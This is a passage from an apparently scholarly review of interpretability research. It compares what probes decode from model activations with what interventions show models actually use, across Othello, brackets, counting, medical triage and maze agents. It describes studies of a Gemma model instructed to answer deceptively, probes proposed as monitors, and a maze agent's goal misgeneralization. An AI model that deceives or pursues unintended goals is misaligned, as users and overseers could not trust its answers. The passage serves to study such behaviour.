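Editing a single layer is often not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc in the fifth layer, and the probe showed the original disc again in the sixth. The change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and they suggest two reasons. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so information from before the edit remains available to later layers. Later components may also compensate for the edit, as they sometimes do after an ablation. Someone who edited one layer and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the board.

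A successful edit can also mislead, because the model may normally compute its output another way. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the model first had the whole board right with the layer at which it first had all the legal moves right. From about move 30, it increasingly often had the moves right before the board. Editing the board after move 30 still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. The model's representation of the board can therefore determine the moves late in the game, but without an edit, a simpler calculation may often produce them. For example, as the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, whatever surrounds it.

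The model also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 percent at the 58th move. This measure is stricter than the 0.01 percent error rate, which counts only the top prediction.

### Which legal move?

The edits explain which moves the model treats as legal, but not why it prefers one legal move to another. The model trained on random games has little such preference. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how it learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. If there are eight, someone who knows the board can list them all but has only a one-in-eight chance of predicting which one random sampling will pick.

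Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, in which players choose moves to win. They measured how much each square mattered to a prediction by editing the square and recording the change in the predicted move's probability. The squares that mattered in the model trained on random games were almost always those that made the move legal, but many other squares also mattered in the championship model. Predicting the championship model's choice would require knowing how it weighs these squares, which we can't learn from the board alone.

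The board also explains less completely which moves the championship model treats as legal. The model's top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, and the best probe was wrong on 9.4 percent of squares. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that such a model can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Something about the order of moves must therefore be affecting the prediction.

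Results for chess are less favourable than those for Othello. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on chess games and had a program play white against them, using only legal moves, to provoke an illegal reply. One version of the program chose whichever move made a linear board probe most wrong. If the models relied on the board state decoded by the probe, this attack should have worked well. Against all twelve models trained on random games, it worked less often than playing random moves. Against one of them it succeeded 54.1 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for random moves and 97.2 percent for a program that directly maximised the probability of an illegal reply.

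Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of the models. But their probes read the last layer, and a model could have used the board in an earlier layer and kept only an imperfect copy. The attack is therefore better evidence against relying on that probe than against the models using a board representation at some layer.

### Matching brackets

In a string of nested brackets such as ([{}]), the next bracket to close is always the most recently opened one, known as the top of the stack. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models were right at least 98.2 percent of the time on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart.

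The researchers looked for three quantities. A probe's estimates of depth, the number of brackets still open, had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. The correlation was 0.35 for the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. A probe identified the third quantity, the top of the stack, perfectly. It was also visible in the second layer's attention, nearly all of which went from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket.

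Removing the two directions most closely tied to distance did not change accuracy, although removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 points. Removing depth had no effect in models trained on harder versions of the task. But in those models, blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

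It is unsurprising that depth made no difference, because the type of bracket that must close depends only on the top of the stack. A test of matching therefore gives a model little reason to use depth, much as sentence pairs all in the past tense gave the inference networks no reason to use tense. The result does not settle whether the removed directions were unused, because the probes read the final layer's output, by which point attention has already retrieved the matching bracket. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions aligned with their probes from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. The share of attention on the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89.

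So directions that looked irrelevant at the end of the network had probably helped find the bracket earlier. The drop may partly reflect general damage, since the test removed 8 to 32 of the model's 64 dimensions and the researchers report no comparison with random directions.

They also used activation patching to locate the retrieval step. They changed an opening bracket so that the model gave the wrong answer, then restored activations from the original run at one point at a time. Restoring a position before the second layer's attention did not help, while restoring the same position afterwards always recovered the answer. The researchers point out that this recovery is guaranteed, because the rest of the computation then repeats the original run exactly. The informative result is therefore the failure of the earlier restoration.

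Another model that solves the same task may work differently. One of the training runs put the retrieval step in the first layer instead of the second. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) varied the architecture and learning rate and found that most of the attention patterns transformers learned on bracket strings did not follow the stack.

### Counting objects

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each. It also computes a separate vector, the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches. The classifier normally predicts the label from this vector. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it eventually did without error.

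They then took an image of two shapes, A and B, and made a copy without B. They inserted the vector for A from the two-shape image at the same place in the one-shape image. If the vector described only A, this would have no effect, because A is the same in both images. In the middle layers, the insertion changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1.

| Vector | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does swapping the vector change the answer? |
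|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

Choosing which vectors to monitor based on the probes would have meant monitoring the shape vectors in the final layers, which have no influence on the answer, instead of the influential ones in the middle layers. This mismatch is partly due to the architecture, because when the classifier reads only the CLS token, nothing left in the shape vectors after the last attention step can affect the answer.

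The weak reading in the middle layers may also be partly due to the probe's task, which was to predict the exact count after training on only about 750 images, with 768 numbers per vector. A much rougher signal that another shape is present could be enough to change an answer from 1 to 2. Consistent with this, when Huang and Chang inserted vectors from a four-shape image into a one-shape image, the answer rose to 2 or 3 but never reached 4. The vectors seem to carry partial evidence about the number of shapes, which later layers combine. Huang and Chang saw the same pattern in 20 pairs of images, but all with a single trained model.

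Locating information by patching does not necessarily show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) examined this with facts stored in language models. A common way to locate a fact is to corrupt the prompt, restore the original activations in one layer at a time, and see which layer brings back the right answer. The paper compared those results with how well editing each layer's weights overwrote the fact. The layers that best restored a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit, and edits often worked in layers where this method had not located the fact. The edits changed weights instead of activations, but the lesson for interpretation is similar, because a successful edit in one layer does not prove that the information was stored there.

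### An algorithm suggested by the probes

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with an obvious step-by-step solution. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model must report the digit of N at that position in base B:

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 100/16 = 6.25, which rounds down to 6, and 6 is the answer. Three ten-layer transformers averaged 99.83 percent on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

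The probe results suggested that the models compute the formula in stages. A linear probe on the vectors at D's position in the prompt explained essentially all of the variance in B^D and 96 percent of the variance in N/B^D. The final answer was easiest to read late in the network, at the positions that produce the output. Linear regression on N, B and D explained only 25 to 50 percent of the variance in these quantities, so the probes were not just reading the inputs.

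To find out what information the output positions take from the D position, the researchers replaced only that information. They ran a second prompt, the donor, and had the output positions read the donor's vectors at D, leaving everything else unchanged. They preferred this to blocking the route from D to the output positions, because blocking can put the model in an unnatural state. Blocking had lowered accuracy to 32 percent, which shows that the route matters but doesn't show what information it carries.

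In the example, a donor with N = 200 has the quotient 12.5, so it should change the answer from 6 to 12 if the outputs use the quotient at the D position. A donor with D = 0 should change the answer to 4, the last digit of 100 in base 16, whether the outputs use the quotient or only D. Over all the prompts tested, donors that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer, while donors that differed only in D changed it to the donor's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The quotient was present at the D position, but the outputs used only D from there.

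A search for the connections the models need gave a similar result. With 28 percent of the possible routes between positions, the models still got 93.4 percent of answers right, and those routes mostly carried N, B and D to the output separately. Darade and Thorat's result shows that the answer does not depend on the copy of the quotient that the probes read. They do not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, though, so the models may still compute the quotient there and use the formula.

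Probes could also read some of the intermediate quantities from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. A random network mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a probe can sometimes compute a quantity from that mixture. An auditor who found the quotient in a trained model would need to probe an untrained version before concluding that training put it there.

### Readable early, rarely steerable

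In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) measured readability and control at eight checkpoints during the training of six Pythia language models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, Xun trained a probe for the correct answer to simple tasks, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the answer's score. The probes were nearly perfect from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, but the models' outputs took much longer to reflect the answer. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the end.

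Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It pushed answers the wrong way in four and the right way in one. Most of the directions were readable throughout and never became effective, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal. The five exceptions are weak evidence. Xun counted an effect as significant if it was at least two standard deviations from the average effect of random directions, and chance alone would produce about two such results in 48 comparisons.

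Adding a fixed amount to the activations is also a relatively larger change at some stages of training than at others. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at the first checkpoint to 2.16 at the last. Adding 1 is therefore about 26 times the usual size at the first checkpoint, which may produce quite unnatural activations, and less than half the usual size at the last. All four harmful effects occurred within the first 2,000 steps. Xun tried several strengths and reports that the response stayed flat wherever steering had no effect, so weak steering does not fully explain those cases.

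A model may use a property in its decisions even if an attempt to steer that property fails to change them. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether the language model Gemma 3 4B takes different risks after settled gains and losses than after ones that exist only on paper. They found a direction that separated the two situations, including in new prompts. Steering along it left the median wager unchanged and slightly raised the average wager whichever way they pushed. But steering also barely changed the model's answers when they asked it directly whether an outcome was settled. Pushing towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 percent. Steering along this direction may be a poor way to change the model's representation of the concept, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about whether the concept influences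 wagers.

The success of an intervention can depend heavily on how researchers derive the direction they use. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tried to change the category a model assigns to an item, such as changing a city's country from India to Japan. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions obtained by averaging the activations for each category succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for directions based on how the model itself computes the category from the item. An experimenter who tried only averaging would have greatly underestimated how much the model uses this information.

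Better directions did not make steering reliable in every model. With the same method, categories of living things were 80 percent decodable in Qwen3 14B, but steering succeeded only 12 percent of the time. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90 and 65 percent. Qwen3 14B may rely less on these directions, or it may resist or repair the edits better, and we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

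### Features a probe shares with the model

Changing activations along a probe's direction can be a poor way to change a model's behavior, partly because the direction mixes features the model uses with others that only help the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and took a published probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to small changes in each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

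They then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The probe's direction influences the model, but the features most aligned with it account for less of that influence than the shared features do. Taking out the 16 most aligned features removed more than twice as much of the activation as taking out the shared ones, so the size of the edit does not explain the shared features' greater influence. The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Shared features then changed 12.2 percent of answers, while an equal number of features ranked highly only by the probe changed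 8.5 percent.

Alignment is a poor guide partly because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its activity multiplied by its alignment. A feature with alignment 0.9 and activity 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with alignment 0.3 and activity 2 contributes 0.6. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features with a method that takes activity into account, removing them changed 17.6 percent of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The probe was therefore a good source of information about what the model uses, but only when its weights were combined with feature activity. These results come from one layer of one model.

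In a test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the changes did not make the model more honest. Removing more features did not always change more answers. Removing 96 shared features changed 31 percent of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10 percent, because the lowest-ranked ones had been pushing the answer the other way. An experiment that removed only the full set would have missed most of the features' influence.

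## Medical triage: hazards that a model's activations reveal and its answers miss

If a model's output is wrong but its activations contain the right answer, someone could read the answer from the activations or steer the model towards it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried both in medical triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care. They concluded that language models have nearly perfect knowledge of which patients are in danger but often fail to act on it. Their data better support the weaker claim that a classifier trained on the activations can do much better than the model's own answers.

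### Reading hazards from 400 messages

The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 400 patient messages and notes, and asked it whether each contained a hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug combination, and that 256 were benign. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider", and counted the case as flagged if it found one. Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45 percent, and 40 of the 256 benign cases.

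Basu and colleagues also averaged the activations over each prompt and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the physicians' label. On held-out cases, the best probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random hazard above a random benign case, was 98.2 percent. If a probe gave three hazards scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two benign cases 0.5 and 0.1, the hazard would score higher in five of the six hazard-benign pairs, so the AUROC would be 5/6, or 83 percent.

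From these two results, the researchers report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

### Four attempts to correct the answers

They then tried four ways of changing the activations to correct missed hazards. The table also counts hazards that the model flagged before the change but not after.

| Change to the activations | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
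|---|---|---|
| Switch off hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switch off random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Set 20 sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steer at layer 22, strength 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steer at layer 22, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steer at layer 23, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
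| Steer at layer 23, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first attempt used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. Switching off random concepts corrected more errors than switching off the ones associated with hazards, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Steerling-8B was also a poor choice for this test. It flagged 35 percent of hazards and 30 percent of benign cases, so its answers barely distinguished the two. The researchers report no probe showing that its activations distinguished them better.

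For the second attempt, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in detected hazards, or to twice that level. No classification changed. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. Later layers did undo some edits in Othello-GPT, but it would be surprising if they did so in every case here. The edit may have been too small to matter, or may not have reached the model at all. Showing that editing some feature could change Qwen's replies would have helped to rule this out, but Basu and colleagues report no such test.

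The autoencoder was probably also too poor to support a conclusion. The researchers trained its 16,384 features on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per feature, all from the same 400 cases. It used an average of 1,455 features to describe each vector of 3,584 numbers, instead of just a few. The researchers say no pretrained autoencoder was available for the model, but Neuronpedia's *Qwen2.5-7B-IT* (2025), a page in an online library of interpretability tools, lists one released in September 2025 with about 131,000 features.

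The last two attempts are nearly the same experiment, since both add a multiple of the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At strength 1, neither had a net benefit, and a random direction did about as well, correcting seven cases and losing seven. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction corrected three cases and lost nine, so the chosen direction probably has a real effect.

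It is unclear whether this effect improved triage, because Basu and colleagues report no results for benign cases under steering. Steering may have made Qwen more likely to flag any case as hazardous. If it had changed Qwen's answers to the 216 correctly handled benign cases at the same rate as its answers to the missed hazards, it would have caused about 52 false alarms.

They also steered along a direction about 60 degrees away from the one that separates hazards from benign cases, so their failure to correct 76 percent of the missed hazards is weak evidence that Qwen can't use the information the probe found. Better evidence comes from *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), where steering along a direction that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones barely changed the model's behaviour.

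### Comparing the probe with the answers

AUROC and sensitivity are different measures, so subtracting one from the other does not measure a gap in knowledge. In the five-case example, flagging every score above 0.95 gives a sensitivity of 0 percent, and flagging every score above 0.3 gives 100 percent. The AUROC is 83 percent either way because it does not depend on the threshold.

The probe still outperforms Qwen's answers when we score both by the same measure. If ties count as half, the AUROC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of benign cases it leaves unflagged). Qwen's answers have an AUROC of (45.1 + 84.4)/2, or about 65 percent, compared with 98 percent for the probe. Qwen classified 70 percent of all cases correctly, and the probe 96 percent.

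Some of this gap comes from the program that classified the replies. Qwen was told that a care coordinator had shared the message, so it often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the program's list of phrases. With a longer list, sensitivity rose from 45 to 73 percent, or 105 of 144 hazards. If the longer list still counted all the original detections, Qwen had caught about 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed.

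Basu and colleagues point out that the original list applied equally to replies with and without steering. But they also used the list to choose the cases from which they computed the steering direction. The direction may therefore partly reflect how Qwen words its advice, and some of the 19 corrections may be only changes of wording.

The probe also had the advantage of learning from the physicians' labels, which Qwen did not. Each probe trained on about 320 labelled cases and was tested on the remaining 80. Qwen had only a general instruction, although the physicians counted problems with privacy and with taking prescriptions as hazards. A good reply to a privacy problem might contain none of the phrases on the list. A fairer comparison would give Qwen labelled examples too.

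The researchers also say the model "knows that it knows", because the steering direction separates detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 81 percent. But they computed that direction from the same 144 hazards and report no test on new ones. With 3,584 dimensions and so few cases, a direction computed this way can separate two groups even if the cases were assigned to them at random.

### Who wrote the message

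A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases for the study, and the other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Source | Hazards | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe could do well just by recognising the source. Suppose it gives every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. A random hazard is physician-written with probability 132/144 ≈ 0.917, and a random benign case is real with probability 188/256 ≈ 0.734. The hazard scores higher if both are true, and the two tie if they come from the same source, so the AUROC is

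0.917 × 0.734 + ½ (0.917 × 0.266 + 0.083 × 0.734) ≈ 0.83.

Without using any medical information, this probe would also "detect" 132 of the 144 hazards, twice as many as Qwen. Many of the 3,695 autoencoder features that the researchers linked to hazards could likewise reflect the source.

Basu and colleagues do not test the probe within each source, but their overall result is too high for the source to explain all of it. The 144 hazards and 256 benign cases form 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs. If the AUROC pools the scores of all 400 cases, the probe ranks about 680 of these pairs wrongly. Both cases are physician-written in 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if all 680 errors were among these, the AUROC for physician-written cases would still be about 92 percent. Both cases are real messages in only 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs, so the lower bound from the same calculation is only about 70 percent.

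The probe therefore separates hazards from benign cases well among the messages the physician wrote, but it might rely on telltale words. Its AUROC is already 96.4 percent at the first layer, before most of Qwen's processing. Activations this early, averaged over a message, probably reflect little more than its vocabulary.

To check this, one can train a classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts, fitting the same kind of classifier to word counts that give rare words more weight. *Structured but Silent* (2026) adds a harder test, with 220 requests worded to mislead. Its probes use Llama 3.1 8B's activations to predict which capabilities a request calls for, and they beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. Basu and colleagues report no such comparison.

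The activations retain so much of the input that we should expect them to contain the evidence of a hazard. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object. Linear probes on the models' activations could also recover almost everything else about the scene, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. If Qwen's activations preserve most of a patient's message, a probe trained on physicians' labels can learn to identify hazards from the message's content, even if Qwen never identified them.

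### Right values behind wrong answers

A controlled task can rule out differences in source and vocabulary. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with a long stretch of filler after each. The filler repeats the rival value 12 times, and the prompt then asks for the value of KEY1. The values come from a set of about 50 words, so guessing is right about 2 percent of the time.

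With 256 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered 20 percent of the questions correctly. In 64 percent of its errors, it gave a wrong word from the list of possible values. The researchers trained a linear probe on half the trials and tested it on such errors in the other half. At the final layer, the probe recovered the right value 73.9 percent of the time.

At the embedding layer, before information from the rest of the prompt could reach this position, the probe was right only 1.9 percent of the time, so the model itself must have carried the value there. The effect was smaller in the other settings, where the probe recovered 12 to 39 percent of the values.

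Karim and colleagues describe the loss in terms of information. By the data processing inequality, the output step must have lost some if the probe's reading carries more information about the correct value than the model's choice does. To estimate each amount of information I from accuracy, the researchers use Fano's inequality. For M equally likely values and an error rate ε, with h(ε) the entropy of a yes-or-no event that has probability ε,

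I ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1).

With 50 values, the model chose correctly 25.5 percent of the time, which implies at least 0.45 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The probe's accuracy implies 2.32 nats, but this is only a rough guide because it comes from error trials alone. The difference does not prove that information was lost, since 0.45 is a minimum. A model that always replaced the right word with a different one according to a fixed code would have zero accuracy but lose no information. Here the rival value is a poor clue to the correct one, so much of the difference is probably a real loss.

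The probe and the model's output layer both apply roughly linear functions to the same vector, like the two heads that made opposite decisions about (1, −1). In the task as described, however, the question is always about KEY1, so the probe could learn to output the first value without using the question. Sometimes asking for KEY2 would test whether the activations also indicate which value is the answer.

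With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that distance caused the errors, but it doesn't show that the model could have used what was already in its activations, because each restatement supplies the value again.

### A gap that depends on the question

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a similar gap for questions about cause and effect. They trained a probe on commonsense prompts, then tested it on 80 prompts with evidence that contradicts common sense, for instance that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across nine models, the probe identified the causal direction that the evidence supported at least 96.9 percent of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5 percent of the time.

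Ding and Zhang explain that the answers revert to common sense, but a model that always followed common sense would be wrong on nearly all these prompts, not half of them. Several models said yes almost every time. Two always said yes, so their accuracy was 47.5 percent, the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. Qwen2.5-7B also scored only 53.7 percent on the commonsense prompts, so its trouble with yes-or-no questions is not specific to surprising evidence.

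The same model was right 98.8 percent of the time when it chose between two options that stated the causal directions. This is better evidence than the probe that the model can work out the answer, because this test involved no training on the labels. The correct direction was option A, which could have helped the model if it prefers A. But the model chose A less than 40 percent of the time when the options were "Yes, c causes e" and "No, c does not cause e", so a preference for A can't fully explain its accuracy.

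The probe's result is harder to interpret, because the labels partly coincided with how the researchers phrased the questions. Probes trained on one phrasing averaged only 67 percent on others. Ding and Zhang therefore base their claim about the probe on a more controlled set of prompts, which separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On the main version of this set, the probe and the yes-or-no answers were both always right, so there was no gap between them.

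They also tried to correct 42 wrong answers by replacing the last token's activation with one from a prompt that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of them, compared with 13 for activations from random prompts. But they made the replacement after the model's last layer, and the output depends only on that activation, so the model gave the other prompt's answer.

### All the facts and no solution

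Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found that models often read facts correctly but chose wrongly, though they declined to conclude that the models had solved the problem internally. They showed vision-language models a grid of cards, each describing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items, and asked them to choose a set of items that satisfied every constraint. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but only 19.75 percent of its choices from eight cards were valid.

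Difficulty reading the full grid was not the main reason the models failed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly on 362 of 400 eight-card grids, but made a valid choice on only 5.8 percent of those 362. Presenting the cards as text raised Gemma-3-27B's score only to 33.5 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded 97.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the right items and asked only for their labels, but only 12.25 percent of the time when it had to find a valid set itself.

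Linear probes on the activations predicted better than chance whether each item belonged to the solution. With eight cards shown as images, their AUROC averaged 69 to 73 percent, depending on the model. Dai and colleagues give two reasons not to treat this as a hidden solution. A probe may use information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, and separate predictions about the items may not form a valid set. Even if eight independent predictions were each right 90 percent of the time, all eight would be right only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸).

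They also made versions of the grids with a tempting but incompatible item, and kept the cases where that item caused an error. With four cards, replacing all of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's prompt activations at the first layer with those from the original grid corrected 96 percent of the errors, which is unsurprising because it nearly amounts to showing the model the original grid. The same replacement corrected 88 percent at layer 24 but only 3 percent at layer 27, where it was too late to change most answers.

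Researchers can also look for this kind of gap without a probe. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of cases, the models mentioned the correct next step in their written reasoning but chose something else. This gap is much smaller than the one in the triage study, and even these figures may overstate it, since a model can mention an option without judging it the best.

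### The probe as a monitor

Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe to flag cases for human review. This doesn't require settling what Qwen knows, because the probe is a separate consumer whose decisions people can test. The triage and KEY1 experiments show that a newly trained consumer can extract correct answers where the existing one gets them wrong, as a new last layer did for Waterbirds.

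The triage probe would still need testing on many more real messages, since only 12 of those in the study, or 6 percent, contain hazards. At that rate, a monitor that caught 90 percent of hazardous messages and wrongly flagged 10 percent of benign ones would raise 94 false alarms for every 54 correct ones.

A probe that detects hazards well would also predict Qwen's replies poorly. The best probe made only 15 errors in 400 cases, so it must have recognised at least 129 of the 144 hazards. Anyone who used its readings to predict Qwen's replies would have expected about twice as many flags as the original count found. Predicting the replies would require training a probe on the replies themselves, which may be harder. When Dai and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be valid, the probes reached an AUROC of only 52 to 61 percent on eight-card images.

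## Two agents in mazes: what they represent and where they go

Most of the decisions examined so far stand alone, such as choosing a label, the next word, or an answer about a patient. An agent makes a series of decisions, and each move changes what it observes next. Researchers often divide its policy into three parts. A belief gives a probability to each possible state of the world. A value is a number for how desirable a state is. A decision rule turns beliefs and values into an action, such as by picking the one with the highest expected value. Knowing one part is not enough to predict the action, as with the two agents that gave danger the same probability but had different thresholds for fleeing.

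### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It takes an image of the whole maze as input, moves one square at a time and has no memory between moves. During training it received a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares.

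When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts competently but pursues something its designers did not intend.

To find out what the choice depends on, Mini and colleagues used about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight line between those two points. The longer each distance was, the less likely the agent was to go to the cheese.

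The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Dropping it lowers accuracy to 75.9 percent, while dropping either of the others lowers it by less than one point. An earlier blog post with the same title as the paper (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze in which the agent makes a four-square detour for the cheese. In another maze, where the cheese is farther from the corner, the agent does not make a two-square detour.

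The paper also concludes that the agent is drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if walls make the route long. The evidence for this is weaker. Of thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions, three had no regression weight on straight-line distance to the cheese, and one had a weight with the opposite sign.

### Eleven channels and one activation

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels while moving the cheese and found eleven whose high values follow it. They then replaced the activations in those eleven channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore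 affect the decision mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information that affects it.

The result is weaker when averaged over every square of 30 mazes. Turner and colleagues found that replacing the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Most squares in a maze have only one sensible move, which may explain why all these changes are small.

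The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. They chose a square and set the activation at the corresponding grid point in channel 55 to 5.5, and the agent often went to that square instead of the cheese. To measure success, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the target.

| How they set the target, in 13 × 13 mazes | Average probability per move |
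|---|---|
| One activation in channel 55 | 0.647 |
| One activation in each of the eleven channels | 0.695 |

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

These figures are geometric means of the probabilities of the moves along a path, so they can be much higher than the share of attempts in which the agent arrives. Suppose a path has ten moves, and the agent makes nine of them with certainty but takes the correct turn at the only fork 5 percent of the time. The geometric mean is 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74, which is higher than both averages in the table, but the agent would follow the path only once in 20 attempts. Since the agent also chooses between cheese and corner at a fork, this measure can overstate how well an edit controls that choice. The edits worked less well for targets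 far from the usual route to the corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent went to the top right in most of their examples.

### What the cheese channels leave open

The eleven channels carry a location that anyone can see in the picture of the maze, so reading them adds little to a forecast of whether the agent will choose the cheese or the corner. The 82.4 percent accuracy came from watching the agent in thousands of mazes, without using its activations. To derive the choice from the activations, an observer would need to know how the later layers weigh the cheese against the corner. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

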